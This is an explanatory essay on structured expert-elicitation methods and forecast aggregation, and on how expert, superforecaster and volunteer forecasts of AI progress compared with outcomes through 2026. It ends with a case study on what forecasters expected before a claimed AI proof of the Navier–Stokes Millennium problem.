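Incentives affect how hard people work, but they don't correct a misread question or supply a fact someone lacks. The Delphi method tries to do both through repeated rounds. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The method assumes that people revise because of good arguments. If they just move towards the middle, the group looks more certain without having learned anything.

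The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion. Experts research the question and answer privately, then compare answers and talk through the differences with a facilitator. They answer again in private, without having to agree, and the facilitator averages the second answers.

Experts using IDEA estimate a quantity by giving its lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the chance that the truth lies within the range. Suppose an expert's best guess for a milestone is 2038, with a range of 2032 to 2050 and 60% confidence in that range. To compare experts, the facilitator rescales each range to the same confidence level, such as 80%. The distances from the best guess are multiplied by 80/60, from 6 and 12 years to 8 and 16, so the range becomes 2030 to 2054. This scaling is a convention, and the expert might have chosen a different 80% range.

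### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, the experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the answer. If an expert's percentiles are right, about 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest.

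| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in 10 questions | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Farah | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| George | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that, if the expert's percentiles were right, the results would be at least this far from what was expected. George's ranges were much too narrow, and six of the ten answers fell outside them. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. Information scores usually vary much less than calibration scores, so George's narrow ranges can't make up for his poor calibration.

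Early tests of Cooke's classical method compared weighted and equally weighted answers on the same questions used to set the weights, which favours the weighted answers. Robert Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights and found that weighting had no clear advantage on the omitted questions. Cooke objected that this test is biased against weighting, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight for that question.

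Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the experts' weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, down from 32 when they used the same questions to set and test the weights. The score used for this comparison multiplies calibration by informativeness. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted answers were about three quarters as well calibrated as the equally weighted ones, but scored higher because they were about twice as informative. Someone who mainly fears overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights.

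Applying the method to AI milestones also requires suitable test questions. Experts who know this year's benchmark scores may have no special insight into when AI will automate an occupation, so scoring experts on unsuitable questions, however precisely, can give most of the weight to the wrong people.

### What 272 experts expected of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025 to ask 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In later rounds they saw histograms of the group's answers and other experts' anonymous reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

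The average expert gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures against them. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That figure fell to 12% if organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts, though each expert had to imagine what those would be.

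The figures record what this panel believed in late 2025. The 95% interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects which experts were chosen and how many, and the true risk could lie well outside it. Saeri and colleagues note that the panellists were risk specialists without a forecasting record, and that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so some risks were rated by as few as 34 people.

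The definition of a catastrophe was also very broad. It covered more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or "civilizational-scale" damage to things like democracy, so two experts who both answered 20% may have had very different events in mind. The first two thresholds also treat one death as equivalent to a loss of $100,000.

A reader can't combine the 18 risks into a probability of at least one catastrophe, because the categories overlap, the risks are probably correlated, and Saeri and colleagues never asked for the combined probability. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, that probability would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

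### Combining the answers

Researchers usually have to combine several forecasts into one, whichever procedure they use. Suppose five people put the chance of reaching a milestone by 2036 at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The last column of the table shows the result if the lowest forecast is 0.1% instead of 5%.

| Rule | Original forecasts | With 0.1% in place of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 20% |
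| Mean | 31% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 13% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 16% | 5% |

The mean forecast's Brier score is better than the average of the five individual scores whether or not the milestone happens. The difference equals the variance of the forecasts, here 0.074. AI Impacts also takes the mean when it combines its respondents' fitted date curves.

The geometric mean of odds gives the same result as averaging the log-odds. The researcher takes the fifth root of the product of the five odds, which here is 0.33, and converts it back to a probability, 25%. This method gives near-certain answers extra influence, which is useful if the sceptic who answered 0.1% knows something decisive, but harmful if 0.1% was a careless way of writing "unlikely".

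Extremising moves the combined forecast further from 50% by raising its odds to a power above 1 (1.5 in the table). It is used because people who hold different pieces of evidence should be more confident together than any of them is alone. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds independent evidence that doubles the odds of an event. Each forecasts 67%, so their average is also 67%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should forecast 80%, because the odds multiply to 4 to 1. If both had instead read the same article, the right forecast would still be 67%.

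Extremising forecasts from AI researchers who read the same papers could therefore exaggerate a shared error. Researchers normally choose the power by checking which value worked best on past questions, but few comparable questions have resolved for distant milestones. The extremised 16% is also an attempt at a better forecast, so the median and the five original answers are more useful as a record of what the five expected.

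## Forecasting panels and tournaments, and how their AI forecasts turned out

Since 2021, several organisations have collected numerical forecasts about AI from large groups, and enough of the questions now have answers to check how accurate the forecasts were. Most of these questions are about test scores, which are easy to verify within a year or two.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned an early set of AI forecasts in 2021 through Hypermind, a platform that runs prediction contests. The forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on tests including MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from dozens of subjects). In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt recalls that the forecasters had thought scores as high as the first year's were very unlikely. He and the experts he talked to had also expected slower progress.

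The Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader, four-stage contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, about half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI or nuclear war. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The questions ranged from test scores to existential risk by 2100.

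The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same people about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey. For most quantities, panellists give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and explain their reasoning. The groups of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, although individuals disagreed widely.

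The Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it can tell whether people have changed their minds. It asked in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

Two other sources rely on volunteers. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people through social media and its newsletter to forecast AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so they were unusually confident of fast progress. On Metaculus, anyone can make and revise forecasts. It also runs contests such as the seasonal Metaculus Cup, where human entrants share $5,000 in proportion to their points. AI entrants took first, second and fifth place in the contest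 that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Researchers who want to measure people's expectations now have to separate the human entrants from the AI ones.

### Reading LEAP's date for general AI

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists about artificial general intelligence (AGI), using a demanding definition. A commercially available AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

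Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this will happen if it does. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8, the median chance that AGI arrives before 2100, gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These overall figures are approximate because they treat medians from different questions as one person's beliefs.

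### When a share of votes becomes a probability

Another LEAP question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". In the first release of their report, Murphy and colleagues presented these predicted shares as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

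Yarrow Bouchard objected to this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer, 30%, as someone who is 99% sure. Neither answer shows how likely they think slow progress is.

The table shows three hypothetical panellists who would all expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

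| Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" otherwise | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20 = 23% |
| 20% | 75% | 10% | 0.20 × 75 + 0.80 × 10 = 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 0.40 × 50 + 0.60 × 5 = 23% |

The expected share is certain to equal the probability only if a panellist thinks the panel will be unanimous and correct. Even then, panellists have to know to report an average. The panellist in the second row could reasonably have answered 10%, the share they think is most likely.

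One of the report's authors replied that asking about the panel's future verdict lets the Institute reward accurate answers, much as reciprocal scoring does. This is a good reason to ask the question, but the answers still aren't probabilities of rapid progress. By December 2025, the Institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

Bouchard also thought the slow scenario described too much progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. There was no slower option. The report's author answered that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. A vote for "slow" could therefore mean anything from no progress at all to the progress described in the scenario.

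### Forecasts and outcomes

The tournament's results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been settled. For these questions, the table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. The AI Digest results come from *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. LEAP's coding forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The later FrontierMath score and both figures for work come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

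| Question | Group | Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | Superforecasters / experts | 2022 | 9.3% / 21.4% chance | Happened |
| Score reached on MMLU | Superforecasters / experts | 2022 | 7.2% / 25% chance | Happened |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | Superforecasters / experts | 2022 | 20.1% / 43.5% chance | Happened |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters / experts | 2022 | 2.3% / 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
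| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | Around the start of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | Around the start of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | Around the start of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | Around the start of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
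| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | Around the start of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most of LEAP | 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | LEAP experts / public | 2025 | 75% / 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | LEAP experts | Nov–Dec 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | LEAP experts / superforecasters / public | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 / 3.5 / 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

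Most groups underestimated progress on the tests. In the tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The AI Digest volunteers did much better, though they still underestimated progress in cybersecurity and computer use.

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depended heavily on who was asked. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The AI Digest volunteers, who had several months' less evidence, had predicted 40% by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. They may have understood the trend better, or their general optimism may have happened to match a year of fast progress.

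Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. On the log-odds scale described earlier, those steps are 0.7 and 0.8, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2.

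But extrapolating in log-odds still requires judgement about where to start the trend. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% in late 2024, until OpenAI announced 24% for its o3 model. Extending the trend from 2% to 40.7% by another nine months gives about 91%, close to the 94% that Todd reports. Starting from 24% gives only 55%. Todd's figure may also not be for exactly the problems LEAP asked about, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a second version of the set.

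### Which LiveCodeBench score?

LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI models on difficult programming problems, and its problem set changes over time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set for the third quarter of 2025. Todd says AI reached 53% by the end of 2025, but he doesn't say which problem set he means.

According to a reader's comment under the Institute's post, the hard subset contained 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. Todd's 53% would be eight out of 15, so he may mean a better result on the same set or a result on another set of similar size. His figure shouldn't replace the 33% until someone identifies the problems it covers.

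Either score is far above the median forecast of 14%, which is about two problems. But a test of 15 problems gives only a rough measure of ability. If the problems are a random sample of similar ones, solving five is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The question also counts the best result on any of the changing sets, so one lucky result on an easy set can raise the outcome. The Institute says the final outcome will be at least 33%, even if models do worse on later sets.

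### Misses that came partly from old data

The forecast for work assisted by AI looks too low, but the panel started from an outdated figure. Murphy and colleagues say that respondents saw a baseline of 2%, from an early version of a study of working hours. Most of the panel expected that share to double to 4%. A later version of the study put the share for November 2024 at between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the outcome of 5.7% is comparable with this revised baseline, the share rose by only about 40%, and the panel overestimated the growth in AI use.

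The AI Digest volunteers also had an outdated baseline for revenue. Their survey showed $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. If they took the old figure as current, their forecast of $16 billion meant 3.4-fold growth. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion and removed roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from revenue growing faster than they expected, by a factor of about 4.8 in one year.

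Revenue kept growing faster than forecast in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Todd says that AI had already reached the 80% time horizon that most people forecast for the end of 2026. This is true of the public's median forecast of 3 hours, but METR's May measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes was still below the experts' forecast of 3 hours and 24 minutes and the superforecasters' 3 hours and 30 minutes. Those two forecasts will probably prove too low, because more than seven months of the year remained after that measurement.

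### Forecasts that were right or too fast

Forecasters did better on AI's effects on the wider economy. Todd says most expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none. This is less impressive than correctly predicting a change, because someone who simply assumed no change would also have been right.

The AI Digest volunteers overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They forecast that a single model would solve 88% of the problems, slightly more than the 87% that at least one of the models Epoch AI tested had ever solved. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

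They were less successful at predicting how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its models. They gave a 60% chance that its rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rose. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Three ratings by one company are too few to say much about their forecasting skill.

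*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating AI research and then improving very rapidly. Todd cites an assessment by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it describes. At that pace, a development that the scenario places 18 months after publication would take 20 to 26 months. Someone outside the project might weigh the many separate predictions differently. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

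The scenario also describes the course of events its authors thought most likely. When a milestone could be delayed for a long time, its most likely date comes before its median date, so events could easily run slower than the scenario without contradicting its authors' beliefs.

Todd says the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but "only a little". By his own rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long.

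### How much the misses prove

Four misses on AI questions are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same advances in language models affect all of them. Suppose one person held the superforecasters' beliefs about the tournament's four AI outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000. But if any world in which AI reaches gold level at the olympiad is also one in which it reaches the other three scores, the chance of all four is simply 2.3%. For the experts, the same two calculations give 1 in 500 and 8.6%. The outcomes are closely related, so the larger figures are probably nearer the truth. The superforecasters were still badly surprised, but perhaps by one fast period of progress and not by four separate events.

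Reviewing forecasts before their deadline can also exaggerate how often people underestimated progress. The best score on a test can only rise, so a forecast that is too low is proved wrong as soon as a model beats it, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. In October, Todd reviewed forecasts for the end of 2026. He could already count the low FrontierMath forecasts as misses, but not his own revenue forecast of $225 billion, which may prove too high.

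The choice of questions also affects the results. About half of the AI Digest survey covered tests related to AI research, because its designers wanted to know whether AI would automate that research. Companies work hard on the skills these tests measure, and their models may improve faster on them than on work that is harder to score. The results therefore don't show that people underestimate AI progress in general.

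The tournament's participants were too optimistic about green energy, so forecasters are not always too cautious about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

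Across all 38 settled questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a no-change forecast or a simple extrapolation of the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that it beat the trend extrapolation.

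### From next year's scores to distant milestones

If accurate short-term forecasters shared a view of the distant future, a researcher could give that view more weight. The Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

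One reason may be that people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how strongly they think progress on tests indicates progress towards AGI, so both could predict every score correctly and still disagree.

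Superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions with much shorter time horizons. LEAP's superforecasters qualified mainly by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters were as reliable 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is a small fraction of the time until 2047.

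More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. The result will show how well the participants forecast over eight years, but only on one question, which depends on one person's judgment.

### Why Metaculus dates move both ways

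80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts by five types of expert and finds that every group shortened its estimates in recent years. The Metaculus median for general AI has moved both earlier and later over shorter periods, including around the model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied.

Forecasters may move their predicted date later after a release even if the new model is the best so far. If they expected a bigger improvement, the release is evidence that progress is slower than they thought.

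The median date can also move later without any news, because time passes and the milestone hasn't arrived. The hypothetical forecaster in the opening example gave 10% to year 2, 30% to year 3, 20% to year 5, 20% to year 10 and 20% to later dates. Her median was year 5, the first of these dates by which the total reached one half. If three years pass without the milestone, years 2 and 3 are no longer possible, and her remaining 60% is rescaled to 100%. The chance of arrival is then 20/60, or 33%, by year 5 and 40/60, or 67%, by year 10. Her median has moved from year 5 to year 10, although she hasn't changed her mind about how likely the remaining dates are relative to each other. This effect is small over the few weeks around a release, but it matters when comparing medians several years apart. If the median date stays the same for three years, forecasters have probably become more optimistic.

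The median also depends on who is forecasting. If three people answer 2029, 2031 and 2034, the median is 2031. If two newcomers then answer 2040 and 2045, it becomes 2034, although nobody has revised a forecast. To find out whether opinion has changed, a researcher should compare the answers of people who forecast both times, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with LEAP. The resolution criteria must also be the same both times. Metaculus, for example, has several questions about general AI, and some describe a much easier milestone than others.

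## Working out what people expected before a milestone was reached

To judge how surprising a milestone was, a researcher has to reconstruct what people expected before it was reached. Old oil prices are easy to look up, but for an AI milestone there may be only a few survey questions, some thinly traded contracts and remarks in interviews. Because the researcher already knows the outcome, it is also tempting to choose the records that fit it. Working in a fixed order reduces this temptation.

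1. Define the event in words that someone could have used beforehand, including what would count as reaching it.
2. Choose a cut-off date that comes before any leaks or rumours, and ignore everything later.
3. Choose the groups whose expectations matter, such as AI researchers or mathematicians.
4. Collect only forecasts with a date, in the form they had on that date.
5. Convert them to one scale, such as the probability of arrival by a given day, and keep the original figures next to the converted ones.
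6. Write down each source's known bias. In the AI Impacts surveys, for example, people who give probabilities for fixed years imply later dates than people who give years.
7. Report a range for each group. A blend of several groups is a number that none of them believed.

### Why recollections don't count

The fourth step rules out asking people afterwards what they had expected. Baruch Fischhoff showed why in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave five groups a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He didn't tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the others that a different one of four possible outcomes had happened. He asked everyone how likely each of the four outcomes had been.

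Both groups had the same account of the events beforehand. On average, the group that didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while the group that had read that the British won gave it 57%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and their answers were still too high.

People misremember their own forecasts in the same way. For *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Fischhoff and Beyth asked students, before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, to estimate the chances of various events. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given for events they thought had happened.

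In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains of people who say after each advance in AI that "no one ever denied that", when they had denied it themselves. His account of what his colleagues believed twenty years ago is also a recollection, so it needs the same caution.

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses to a large set of AI results that OpenAI released in October 2026. One mathematician, Tim Santens, writes that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Because of hindsight bias, people tend to say they saw a result coming, so his recollection of doubt is more believable. But astonished mathematicians may have been more likely to write in, and he doesn't give a probability.

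### Two measures of surprise

One measure is the probability the forecaster had given to the milestone arriving by the date it actually did. The hypothetical forecaster in the opening example gave 10% to arrival within two years and 90% to arrival within twenty. The measure is therefore 10% if the milestone takes two years, which is early for this forecaster, and 90% if it takes twenty, which is late. Over many milestones, a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities on this measure should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If nearly all of them are below 20%, the forecaster underestimates how fast progress will be.

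The other measure is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

surprise in bits = −log₂(probability)

A probability of 50% gives 1 bit of surprise, 25% gives 2 bits, and 1% gives 6.6 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a 4-bit surprise is as unlikely as four heads in a row from a fair coin. The measure also separates a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1% (10 bits), although they are less than a percentage point apart. It is the logarithmic score described earlier, with a different base.

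Surprise measured in bits doesn't show whether the milestone was early or late, and it depends on how finely the outcome is defined. Suppose a forecaster gives 12% to arrival in 2030, spread evenly over the year. If the milestone arrives in June, the surprise is 3.1 bits for the outcome "in 2030" and 6.6 bits for "in June 2030". To compare groups, a researcher has to define the outcome the same way for all of them. For a milestone that came early, "on or before the actual date" works well.

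### An unsolved problem in mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented an internal AI system's solution to one of them. The problem is whether the equations that describe the motion of fluids can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in finite time. The proof concludes that they can.

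The cut-off date for forecasts has to be earlier than the announcement. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI's project began on 28 August, and on 1 September the company heard that Millennium problems might have been solved. Anyone who had heard such rumours could have raised their forecast, so the end of July is a safer cut-off.

Several dated records survive from before then, but their wordings differ. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI could solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as a Millennium problem. The combined answer was 27 years away, or about 2050. Todd reports a median of about 2054 from the December 2024 survey. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040.

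Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has the strictest wording, requiring that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publish the proof. Two almost identical questions on Manifold asked what year AI would solve a Millennium problem. Both describe the milestone as a formally accepted proof, according to July 2025 copies on Mantic, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and its near-duplicate.

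| Group and date | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | A leading lab could get AI to solve problems of this kind within a year | 50% by about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists | 60% by 2040 |
| Manifold traders, July 2025 | AI produces a formally accepted proof | 31% and 55% for 2025–2029 |
| Metaculus forecasters, January 2025 | AI works independently and a journal publishes the proof | 39% before 2030 |
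| Metaculus forecasters, June 2026 | The same | 27% before 2030 |

The two Manifold figures differ by 24 percentage points, although the questions have nearly the same wording. The first question has the lower figure, even though it offered no dates after 2050, which should have raised its figure for the early years. The markets had 53 and 46 traders betting play money, so neither price is a precise measure of what people expected.

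The researcher needs copies of the Metaculus figures from the right dates. The forecast chance of a solution before 2030 fell by about a third between January 2025 and August 2025 and had hardly changed by June 2026. Only 14 people had answered by January 2025 and 17 by June 2026, so a few newcomers could have caused the fall. Anyone who found only the June 2026 copy would underestimate the chance that forecasters gave in early 2025.

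Other records can't go on the scale at all. In December 2024, the median on Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* was 40%, from 223 forecasters. This median doesn't show when they expected a solution, although it looks like the best-supported figure. A forecaster who expected AI to solve a problem in 2060, before any human did, would also have given a high probability.

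Individual remarks mostly lack numbers too. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, said in February 2026 in The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* that mathematics was "quite 'safe'". Terence Tao, another medallist, told Live Science for *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years, and that some might be high-profile. In July 2026 a third, Jacob Tsimerman, was confident that AI would "very shortly" surpass what professional mathematicians do, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Any probability assigned to "safe" or "very shortly" would be invented, but the remarks do show that eminent mathematicians disagreed widely in the months before the announcement.

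Todd says he gave a 7% chance by December 2027. He also says Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the result, and that Schmidt did so in July 2025. Todd doesn't say when he made his own forecast, so a researcher should find the original before using it.

### How surprising the claim was

None of the groups gave a probability for 8 September 2026, so the researcher has to interpolate. The simplest assumption is that the chance of a solution is the same every year. If a group gives probability P to arrival within T years, its chance of arrival within t years is

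1 − (1 − P)^(t/T)

LEAP's forecast covers about 15.5 years from mid-2025, of which 1.2 had passed by the announcement. The chance of reaching the milestone by then is 1 − 0.4^(1.2/15.5), or 7%.

The yearly chance might instead start low and rise as AI improves. The first column of percentages below uses the gamma curve from the earlier Clara example, stretched to match each group's forecast. The bits are calculated from the rounded percentages, and the table assumes for now that the claim counts for every group.

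| Group | Chance by 8 September 2026, rising | Chance by 8 September 2026, constant | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6.6 or 4.6 |
| LEAP experts | 2% | 7% | 5.6 or 3.8 |
| Manifold, first question | 5% | 9% | 4.3 or 3.5 |
| Manifold, second question | 11% | 19% | 3.2 or 2.4 |

For AI researchers, the solution came at the 1st to 4th percentile of their combined distribution, about 28 years before its median. Assuming a constant yearly chance is probably more accurate for this group. When Grace and colleagues combined the 2023 answers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), they got a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, almost exactly as that assumption implies. Some respondents expect very early dates, and averaging everyone's curves keeps that early probability in the combined distribution.

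Whichever curve is used, the researchers were more surprised than the Manifold traders. The gap between the researchers and LEAP is harder to interpret because it is smaller than the gap between the two columns. LEAP's event was also easier to achieve, since an AI that only assisted would have counted.

The AI researchers' date also looks odd because, in the same survey, they expected HLMI by 2042, twelve years before their date for the mathematics problems. The two dates can both be right, since HLMI only requires machines to beat human workers, and no human had solved the problems. But a historian who used the HLMI date to represent researchers' expectations of AI in mathematics would conclude that they were much less surprised than their answer to the direct question suggests.

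### Whether the claim counts

This assumes that OpenAI's proof is correct and meets each question's criteria. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. A day later, Conover's *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (2026) was more cautious.

OpenAI released the proof as a paper and as code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the paper and the code don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

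Lean also can't confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the problem mathematicians meant. A person still has to check that, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains. In late November, that article listed the Poincaré conjecture, which a human solved, as the only Millennium problem settled before that month's claims. Todd wrote in October that formal validation could take several years. The proof is probably correct, but it doesn't yet have the acceptance that some of the forecasts require.

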